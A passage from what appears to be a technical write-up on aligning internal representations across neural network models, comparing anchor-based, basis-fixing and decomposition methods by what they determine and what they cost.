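Learned anchors can also bring back the alignment problem. *ReLATE* (2026) describes an earlier method, PARAM, that builds each anchor as a weighted average of real inputs' embeddings. The weights are the same in every model, so each anchor rotates with the embeddings. ReLATE instead learns free anchor vectors in each model from paired data. This amounts to fitting an alignment, so it needs the same checks on new data as a Procrustes map.

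### Comparing the costs

The table compares the methods by what they determine and what they cost.

| Method | What it fixes | What stays free | Cost | Works on a finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed basis | Residual axes in the penalised layers | Order and signs; axes with similar variance; which concept goes where | Slightly higher perplexity; new training | No |
| Attention biases | Preferred query-key axes | Order of heads; value axes if their biases have mean zero | Loss fell with three optimisers and rose with AdamW | No |
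| Frozen weights in every layer | Order of neurons | Which job each neuron learns | Can slow training | No |
| Frozen embeddings and outputs | Directions at the two ends | Directions that the middle layers use | Every run must share the frozen weights | No |
| Principal axes or singular vectors | Axes with clearly different variances or singular values | Signs; axes with similar values | One decomposition per layer or head | Yes |
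| Anchor inputs | Coordinates of each activation, up to rotation and scale | Stretches; directions that the anchors miss | Running the anchors through each model | Yes |

Training-time methods can also change the networks we want to study. With Oskin's boundary rotation, early-layer activations spread over about 54 effective dimensions, compared with 24 in ordinary models, although both kinds of model performed equally well. A feature that recurs across seeds trained this way might not recur across ordinary ones. To find out, we would have to compare ordinary runs as well, using a fitted map or a standard form.
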